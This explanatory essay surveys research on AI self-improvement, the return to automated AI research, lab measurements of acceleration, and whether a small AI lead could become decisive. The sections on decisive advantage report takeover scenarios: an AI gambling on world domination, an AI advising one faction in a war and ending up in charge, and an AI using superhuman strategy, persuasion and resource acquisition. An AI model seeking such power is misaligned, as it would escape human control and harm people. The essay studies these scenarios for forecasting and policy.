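Yudkowsky asks how much intelligence an AI would gain by using its intelligence to improve itself, through more computing power, faster chips or better algorithms. He calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment, compares it with the k of a nuclear reactor and describes three cases.

In the "intelligence fizzle", returns diminish quickly. Many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal gain, so an AI that puts w units of work into improving itself might get only log w back. If w is 1,000, the first round yields 6.908 units (using natural logarithms). Adding those to the original 1,000 and repeating the process yields 6.915, so reinvesting the gain makes almost no difference.

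In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, AI research yields about the same returns as research in general has. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and one machine contributes little compared with billions of people. Growth then speeds up gradually as AI takes over more of the work. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.

In the "intelligence explosion", returns are far above the threshold and the AI can reinvest them quickly by rewriting its own software or getting more existing computers. Having to wait for new chip factories would slow the loop, much as delayed neutrons slow a reactor.

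Yudkowsky finds the third case plausible partly because of human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as getting from australopiths to *Homo erectus*, so brains do not seem to have become drastically harder to improve. He admits this argument is very simplified. He also argues that people could never use the gains from farming or science to redesign their own brains, as an AI could redesign its software. That difference is real, but it doesn't show how large the returns would be. He proposed that each side write down its return curve precisely enough that historical evidence could show it to be wrong.

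### How long each doubling takes

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) starts with a hypothetical AI system that can do all the work of AI research. The system writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two copies.

If the second doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months. If the third takes 18, four copies need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two copies finish in a month and a half. When each doubling needs one and a half times as many papers as the last, it takes three quarters as long as the last, and in theory an infinite number of doublings fits into eight months. In practice, physical limits would end the process at some point.

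Eth and Davidson define r, the return to software research, as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. "Software" here means everything about an AI system except its hardware. Software doubles when the same computers can do twice as much research, whether by running more copies of the AI or better ones.

To double software once, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. But if AI does all the research, there is now twice as much software to do that work, so:

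time for a doubling ÷ time for the one before = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month and that the amount of hardware stays the same.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Months for 3 doublings | Months for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 4.2 | 53 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 3.6 | 25 |
| 1.0 | The same | 3.0 | 10 |
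| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| 3.0 | 0.63 times as long | 2.0 | 2.7 |

Progress eventually speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, but the difference is small at first. The first three doublings take 2.7 months if r is 1.2 and 3.6 months if it is 0.8, which would be hard to tell apart with noisy measurements. By the tenth doubling, the gap is almost 19 months.

Progress can also be very fast when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling took three days and r were 0.9, software would double about 30 times in the first year, which is roughly five years of progress at today's rate. The initial speed of automated research may therefore matter as much as r to people living through it.

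### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research has grown. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Tadepalli collects other estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models.

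Most of the central values are above 1, but they are not independent, because Eth and Davidson's paper and Davidson and Houlden's both rely heavily on the same earlier study. The image-recognition figure also measures the cost of training a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running a trained system. Eth and Davidson reply that the two costs have fallen at similar rates in image recognition.

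### A 15 per cent threshold

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues look at how strong the loop is now. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of its elasticities, and progress accelerates without extra staff or computing if:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

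The return to research plays the same role as r, and Cunningham and colleagues put this return at 1 because estimates suggest that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. On past trends, making algorithms three times as efficient adds about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must triple research effort, a gain of about 15 per cent per point, compounded continuously.

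They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 per cent per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had no clear positive effect on engineers' productivity when it came out in February 2025. In a later survey about another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded. At that rate, seven points raise research effort less than twofold.

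Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably exaggerated, which would put the true figure even further below the threshold. But they also think the gain per point has been rising, in which case the average can understate the recent gain. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had quadrupled productivity, the recent gain would be 17 per cent per point, already above the threshold.

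The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table takes different estimates of that rate from the studies they cite and keeps their other numbers.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research | Gain per index point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

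The first three estimates cover only the initial stage of training, and the last covers the whole process. If the last is right and research inputs have only tripled each year, a 9 per cent gain is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But research inputs may have grown faster recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in inputs lowers the return to research and raises the threshold.

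An acceleration could also stop early. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process becomes free, total efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind because AI is likely to help much more with some parts of research than others. AI might speed up progress on code and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, without improving much at messier work.

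### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

Tadepalli argues that an explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and that a single measure of AI progress hides this. In this model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing.

Suppose a laboratory's computers can run enough AI to match the labour of its human researchers. Even if the AI can do every research task, it only doubles the laboratory's labour, so research output can at most double. When the AI learns more tasks, the same computing power is divided among more of them. Running more AI researchers on the same computers requires efficiency gains.

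Efficiency isn't enough either, because the tasks that only people can do limit total output. At the elasticity of substitution Tadepalli uses, 0.61, unlimited AI labour would raise research output only about sixfold if it covered half of all research tasks, and about 370-fold if it covered 90 per cent.

Each requirement has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the work AI does per unit of computing grew about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. Comparing the two growth rates gives an r of 1.07. Under the simple formula above, each doubling would take only about 4 per cent less time than the last.

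The capability estimate relies on METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon, and uses the lengths of 96 METR tasks to estimate how research work is spread across short and long tasks. On these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. The estimated return is 3.45 after excluding the horizon growth that came from more computing.

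Both numbers are very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is the share of simulations that produced an explosion, not the probability of one. The result depends more on how fast efficiency grows than on any other input. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of that growth range from about 9 per cent to more than threefold a year.

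The capability estimate may be too optimistic, because METR's tasks are mostly software problems that a computer can score. AI may not improve as quickly at choosing which research questions to pursue. But if AI becomes much better than any person at making such choices, the model includes this only as a gain in efficiency.

### Why the two estimates differ

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably too weak at present, while Tadepalli finds an explosion about as likely as not in the simulations. Their figures for the return to research are close, at 1 in one paper and 1.07 for efficiency in the other. The papers differ mainly in the period they consider.

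Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's models add enough to research for progress to speed up now. Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually keep speeding up if AI kept taking over research tasks at the rate past trends suggest. The answer can be no to the first question and yes to the second, because AI may contribute little while people still do most of the essential tasks.

They also use different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues rely on what engineers say about their own productivity, so their estimate is only as accurate as those reports. Tadepalli uses measured trends but needs more assumptions to turn them into a forecast about research. Better surveys would help make the first estimate more reliable, and data on how long real research tasks take would help Tadepalli rely less on assumptions.

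### Computing for experiments

Neither estimate settles whether researchers would run out of computing power for experiments. Researchers usually have to test a new training method on a model, which uses computing power that then can't be used to run AI systems as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Tadepalli's model doesn't include experiments.

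Suppose AI multiplies research labour by ten while the computing available for experiments stays the same, and labour and computing start out equally important. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, research output rises to about 3.2 times its original level. If the elasticity is 0.5, output rises to 1.8 times that level, and if every idea needs a fixed amount of computing, output doesn't rise at all. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity from past data on AI companies, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

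Eth and Davidson think there are plausible ways around the limit. More efficient algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more of them. Each new generation of models now takes months, and shorter training runs would also reduce that time.

Other research suggests that this may be harder than it sounds. Hans Gundlach and colleagues traced the sources of a 6,930-fold improvement in the efficiency of language-model algorithms between 2012 and 2023. A factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run, and only a factor of about 2.6 came from changes that help equally at any size. If future ideas are similar, they will achieve much less when computing power stops growing, and small experiments will be a poor guide to what works in large models.

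Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation. Researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more computing each year. If computing stopped growing, they might find more methods that don't depend on that growth. A laboratory could learn a good deal by randomly assigning extra staff to some teams and extra computing to others, though Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive.

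### What the laboratories have reported

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much AI contributes to its research. It divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by the staff time they took and used its own models to rate how far each was automated. On this measure, Claude "led" less than 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August, under human supervision.

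That is a large change in six months, but the share of work AI leads doesn't measure how fast research moves. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, so the gain could be larger.

Anthropic has also reported that its engineers each added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a July note, METR (2026) estimates that this increase would make researchers about 2.8 times as productive if coding used to take half their time, and 2.3 to 2.7 times if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. The gain could be smaller if AI writes longer programs to do the same job. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, checking the code has already become a bottleneck at the company.

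Other evidence comes from staff surveys, which are unreliable. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticises the company for counting a missing survey answer as a negative one, and cites its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also objects that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automates all of it.

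Even accurate productivity figures would not show how much faster AI is progressing. When staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a roughly fortyfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that making researchers work about five times as fast would be enough. The estimates differ mainly because Anthropic and Redwood disagree about how much other inputs, such as computing, limit research.

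### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most direct measurement so far comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers, and published its report on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

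METR was confident that faster growth in training computing had not caused the change, and thought that AI was responsible for most of it by October 2026. Most of AI's contribution came from people using it as an assistant, not from AI working alone. Staff who used the most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

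In Cunningham and colleagues' model, doubling research productivity passes the 15 per cent threshold if the two models are less than about 4.5 index points apart. But working twice as fast doesn't double the output of research that also depends on experiments, and staff may exaggerate their productivity gains.

The measured acceleration was larger than many people had expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that the well-known forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. It also notes that the acceleration is much clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress.

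Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic removed much of the supporting analysis before publication, including the part on possible bottlenecks. METR said it had seen no evidence of significant ones. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

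Progress has sped up by a similar amount before, probably for a different reason. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. The first models trained to reason before answering appeared at roughly the same time. A new method can therefore nearly double the rate of progress without starting a feedback loop.

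In contrast, Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing that progress on real research tasks fell short of forecasts. His figures and METR's cover different companies and measure different things, so both could be right.

Even if AI caused all of the speed-up at Anthropic, that would not prove the speed-up was self-sustaining. Suppose AI doubles researchers' productivity and then stops improving it. Progress doubles in speed at first, but it slows again as ideas get harder to find, unless the company adds more people or computers. Laboratories have been adding both, so a steady or rising rate of progress doesn't show whether the loop could continue without these additions.

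## Whether a small lead in AI can become decisive

If AI research begins to speed itself up, the first developer to reach that point could pull far ahead of the others. In the extreme case, it would have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. Nobody has ever had such a lead, and the United States did not come close even during the four years when it was the only country with atomic bombs.

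### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom compares how long a takeoff lasts with how far the leading project is ahead of the next one. Katja Grace (2014) writes in *Superintelligence 7*, a guide to his chapter on the subject, that this gap was usually between a few months and a few years in past technological races. If takeoff takes days, a project with such a lead will probably finish before its closest rival starts, but several projects will go through takeoff at the same time if it takes decades.

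If takeoff lasts about a year, a small lead may or may not become decisive. Bostrom points out that a second project may start its own takeoff before the leader finishes and still be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence. The gap also depends on how quickly ideas spread and whether a government seizes the project.

He thinks an AI would be more likely than a group of people to use such an advantage, partly because people avoid large risks. A government would probably do nothing if acting meant a 50 per cent chance of ruling the world and a 50 per cent chance of ruin, but a machine might accept those odds.

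### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose two developers improve at the same exponential rate and one is four months ahead. The leader's capability is then larger than the follower's by this factor:

ratio = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

| Capability doubles every | Leader's capability compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 times |
| 4 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |

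If the leader and the follower both grow at the same constant percentage rate, the ratio between them stays the same. The ratio increases if the growth rate rises over time, as in Ord's model, where dA/dt = A² and time is in years. In that model, the leader starts at A = 1 and the follower traces the same curve four months later.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.75 | 1.3 |
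| 6 months | 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 9 months | 4 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 11 months | 12 | 2.4 | 5 |
| 361 days | 100 | 2.9 | 34 |

The lead is four months in every row. If a physical limit then stops progress at 100, the follower reaches 100 four months after the leader and the ratio falls back to 1. The advantage is decisive only if the leader can use it to do something irreversible before the follower catches up.

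The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo similarly argued in *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage* (2019) that a lead of the same length is worth more when technology advances faster. At 60 times the pace of the early twentieth century, six months would bring thirty years of progress, and the army of 1940 could easily have defeated the army of 1910. A short lead can therefore become decisive even if no single invention arrives suddenly.

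The argument is weakest where it assumes that leads stay the same length while everything else speeds up. If rivals can also copy, test and build 60 times as fast, a six-month lead may shrink to three days, and the ratio between the leader and its rivals would be no larger than before.

### From capability to power

A developer whose AI is 34 times as capable as its rival's doesn't have 34 times the rival's power. Grace points out that a model could be worth more than all human labour and still give nobody a decisive advantage, because thousands of owners might be running copies for their own purposes.

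The size of the group matters too. In a reply included in Grace's guide, Paul Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. That would make it equal to a $10 trillion economy, roughly an eighth of world output at the time. A thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. Small armies face a similar disadvantage under Lanchester's square law, in which an army's strength grows with the square of its size.

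One reader objected that a project doesn't need to outproduce the world if it can defeat the main armies or steal what others make. Christiano answered that AI looks better suited to production than to war, which takes a lot of equipment and people. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let the firm take theirs.

Some abilities also bring more power than others. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post on LessWrong, argues that an AI crosses the dangerous threshold when it is better than the best groups of people at real-world strategy, including persuasion, building coalitions and acquiring resources over several years. Such an AI could be bad at many other things, because it could pay people to do them. A commenter replied that skill achieves little without resources. He thought that an AI with superhuman strategy and $10 billion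 could do a fair bit of damage but would be far from dominating the world.

### Cortés and Pizarro

The Spanish conquests in the Americas are the usual example of a small group defeating a very large one. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo argues that the Spanish had only a tiny share of the world's resources, and that their advantage over their opponents in technology and cunning was not enormous.

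Historians of the Spanish conquests put much more weight on local allies and disease. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) lists both among the main causes, along with steel swords. In 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men. He returned with fewer than 1,000 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local soldiers, after smallpox had killed a large part of the city's population, including a new emperor. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war, and an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor too. Some of the Inca held out until 1572.

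Kokotajlo has answers to both points. In his third example, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque used a small fleet to seize several of the most important ports around the Indian Ocean between 1510 and 1515, in places where people had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. He also wrote in a comment on Grace's guide that an AI could have allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow ending up in charge.

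The Spanish conquests are weak evidence about small technological leads, though they are a good reply to anyone who imagines a war of robots against people. The Aztecs had no steel, horses or guns and could neither copy Spanish ships nor attack Spain, whereas rival AI developers read the same research and buy similar chips. The examples also leave out failed expeditions, such as the one Pánfilo de Narváez led into Florida in 1528, which only four of about 300 men survived.

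### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might become dominant without fighting anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, starts from the idea that AI and robots could turn economic output into more labour, which would produce more output. A larger economy would then grow faster than a smaller one. If Y₀ is a country's output at the start and k is a constant, its output at time t is:

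Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Suppose one country begins with 60 per cent of world output and doesn't trade with the others, who all trade with each other. Under exponential growth its share would stay at 60 per cent. Under Davidson's formula it rises:

| Leader's share of world output | Leader's output compared with the start | Everyone else's output compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 times | 1 times |
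| 75% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 16 times | 2.7 times |
| 99% | 196 times | 3.0 times |

The others get three times richer but still become almost irrelevant. The table also shows that the leader's economy has to become 16 times as large before its share reaches 90 per cent.

The 60 per cent is essential. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and if it stopped trading, the other countries could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could raise the American share above half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he suggests a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent, which works if the ratio of American to foreign output rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3. Britain never came close to half of world output. The United States and its allies together already have more than half, so a bloc may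 be a more realistic candidate than a single country.

No country can make everything it needs. American chip production, for example, depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson considers a case in which ending trade cuts every country's output to a third. The leader would recover in about 19 months if its output doubled every year, and in 11 days if it doubled every week. A government might well accept that temporary loss for lasting dominance, or threaten to end trade to get better terms.

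Members of a bloc would also have to trust each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might prevent this, and a single country's government could forbid it.

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that other countries could copy the leader. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly because they could adopt technology that others had developed. Other countries can learn from an AI's answers if they can buy access to it, and can take apart a robot if they can buy one. Davidson also expects American AI companies to compete to sell their services abroad, for example to German factories, which would then build the new robots in Germany. To stop this, the leading country would have to block sales that make it richer.

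He concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether any country would make that effort. A group that had seized power in a coup might, or a bloc of democracies might withhold its technology from authoritarian rivals, as American export controls on AI chips already do on a small scale.

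Such a lead would still be temporary if technology eventually stopped improving, because other countries would catch up. Davidson suggests that a country could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. He leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could claim more than 60 per cent of the solar system.

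### One company against the world

Davidson thinks a single company could also outgrow the world, though he considers this unlikely. Even if it were the only company with advanced AI, and therefore controlled nearly all of the world's high-quality mental labour, it would still have to get things built. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, such as factories, machines and buildings.

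If the company starts with $1 trillion of physical capital, catching up takes between eight and nine doublings. To catch up within a nine-month lead, it would have to double its factories and robots about every month. Davidson estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI, so catching up would take almost nine years. He now thinks faster doubling is more plausible than he did then, because AI might first improve a great deal through better software alone. Governments would have plenty of reasons to intervene in the meantime.

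Estimates like these depend on how hard machines are to build. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an essay by the researchers JS Denain and Anson Ho, who argue that many predictions about nanotechnology and fast spacecraft rest only on AI getting better. They want forecasters to work through the engineering and state their assumptions about AI.

### Why rivals might keep up

Christiano's general argument against dominance is that new technologies normally spread. A small group with a better method still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the method is good enough to make up for the group's size. The group usually earns more by selling its technology than by keeping it secret, since a technology is worth more when more people use it. Grace gives the example of writing, whose inventor could reasonably have expected it to speed up later inventions but would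 have gained little by keeping it secret.

She also notes that an AI project's improvement comes mostly from outside until the project itself contributes most of it. Its competitors benefit from the same outside progress, so they should improve at a similar rate.

Hanson's view that tools improve through many small insights is another reason to doubt that a small lead would become decisive. He spent nine years as an AI researcher and says he never saw one overall design do hugely better than other reasonable designs. Getting many details right mattered more, and a rival can pick up details one at a time. The transformer, a design introduced in 2017, has since become a partial counterexample because it made a very large difference to language models. But its inventors at Google published it, and their competitors were soon using it.

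In a 2020 interview with the charity 80,000 Hours, Ben Garfinkel questioned a different step in the argument, the "brain in a box" scenario, in which the world has little advanced AI until one system suddenly surpasses people. He expected weaker systems to spread through the economy first, which would give people time to notice problems and adapt. This objection is stronger against a takeoff in days than against Kokotajlo's argument, which doesn't require a sudden jump in capability.

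Automation could also make copying harder. Rivals often learn a company's secrets from its employees. A laboratory in which AI does nearly all the research would have few people for a rival to hire or recruit as spies, and its AI might be good at stopping hackers.

### Nuclear weapons

A country that falls far behind economically may still be able to defend itself. North Korea's economy is perhaps a thousandth the size of America's, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion very dangerous. An AI leader that wanted to dominate a nuclear power by force would have to stop nearly every warhead.

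Suppose the weaker country has 100 warheads, and the leader has the same chance of destroying or intercepting each one, independently of the others. The chance that none gets through is that probability raised to the 100th power, the same formula as for tasks with many steps.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Chance of stopping all 100 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

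Attacking would be reckless if the leader had a 90 or even 99 per cent chance of stopping each warhead, but at 99.9 per cent a ruthless government might consider it. Steady improvement in finding submarines and shooting down missiles could therefore have little effect on deterrence for years and then undermine it quickly. But the weaker country can build more warheads. If it has 1,000, a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each one again gives the leader only a 37 per cent chance of stopping them all. The weaker country could also hide its warheads so that if the leader misses one, it is likely to miss others.

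### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that states would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let it reach superintelligence. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think something like it is already the default. Training an advanced model takes large, visible data centres, which a rival could attack with spies, hackers or, as a last resort, missiles.

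They want governments to make this threat more stable by agreeing which projects are acceptable, building data centres away from cities and using AI to help with inspections. They would combine the threat with limits on who can get advanced chips and with more chip production at home.

A delay of a few months is about as long as the leads in question. In the example of accelerating growth, a four-month setback to the leader at any point before the end would wipe out its advantage. The leader can also lengthen its lead by using the same weapon against the follower.

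In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it is worth preparing to deter rivals from building superintelligence by threatening to attack, but he doubts that such deterrence is the default. It works only if each government believes that superintelligence is near and that its rivals agree and would attack. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly guessed that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Superintelligence is much harder to recognise than a bomb, and a government could easily convince itself that nothing much was happening.

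He also doubts that sabotage would stay effective or limited. Human saboteurs become less useful as AI does more of the work and checks it for errors. Developers could strengthen their defences against hackers or spread training across many sites, with some loss of efficiency. Missile strikes on data centres could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold warned in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments watching for large data centres could miss progress from better algorithms, or attack a harmless project by mistake.

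### How long leads have lasted

So far, leads in AI have been short. Epoch AI tracked which model had the highest score on its Capabilities Index from March 2023 to June 2026. GPT-4 led for nearly a year before Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 new leaders, which held the top score for a median of about seven weeks.

| Model | Company | Reached the top | Days at the top |
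|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | June 2025 | 58 |

A model typically holds the record for seven weeks, but a company can lead for longer if its own new model takes the record. OpenAI led for 194 days in a row because its o1 took over from its o1-mini. Globaia, a website that uses Epoch's data, counts 12 times when the record passed from one laboratory to another.

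Many of the changes are also too small to be sure of. In the June data, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0, and the uncertainty around each score was more than ten points wide. The race has remained close since. Globaia puts the record at 174. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in late 2026, entered a rival index from Artificial Analysis (2026) in second place.

The economist Brad DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, argues that if the top model's lead over other models has shrunk from 26 to 6 per cent, AI is no longer a winner-take-all market. Percentages are a poor way to measure the lead, because the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no natural zero. A score of 160 is 6 per cent above 151, but if Epoch added 100 points to every model's score, the same gap would be less than 4 per cent.

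Gaps in time are easier to interpret. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months in the period to October 2025. An open model counts as having caught up when its score is statistically hard to distinguish from that of the older closed model. If it has to score higher, the lag is six months. Epoch AI also measures the best models as improving by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the average gap of 8 points equals about seven months of progress.

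The lag between countries is similar. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, from May 2026, scored about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro from six months earlier.

Globaia reports that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months. At that rate, AI that is four months behind can handle tasks half as long as the leader's can, and AI that is seven months behind can handle tasks less than a third as long. Those gaps give the leader a useful commercial advantage. The advantage would grow much larger if progress accelerated and the lags stayed the same, but the American lead over China hasn't yet been tested under those conditions.

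### What withheld models hide

All these figures describe models that outsiders could test. Epoch warns that its estimate for open models probably understates the true gap, because leading companies don't always release their best models. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which their developers may have targeted more directly.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and that selected partners were already using it. Later that month GPT-5.5 Pro took first place on Epoch's index. Someone who followed only the public ranking could not have known which company had the stronger model internally.

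Suppose one company uses its best model internally for six months before releasing it, while a competitor releases its own after one month. If their public models score the same, the first company is five months ahead, or about 6 points at the recent rate. The public ranking would look the same if the competitor were the one delaying release. Under MAIM, a government would have to use information like this to decide whether to attack.
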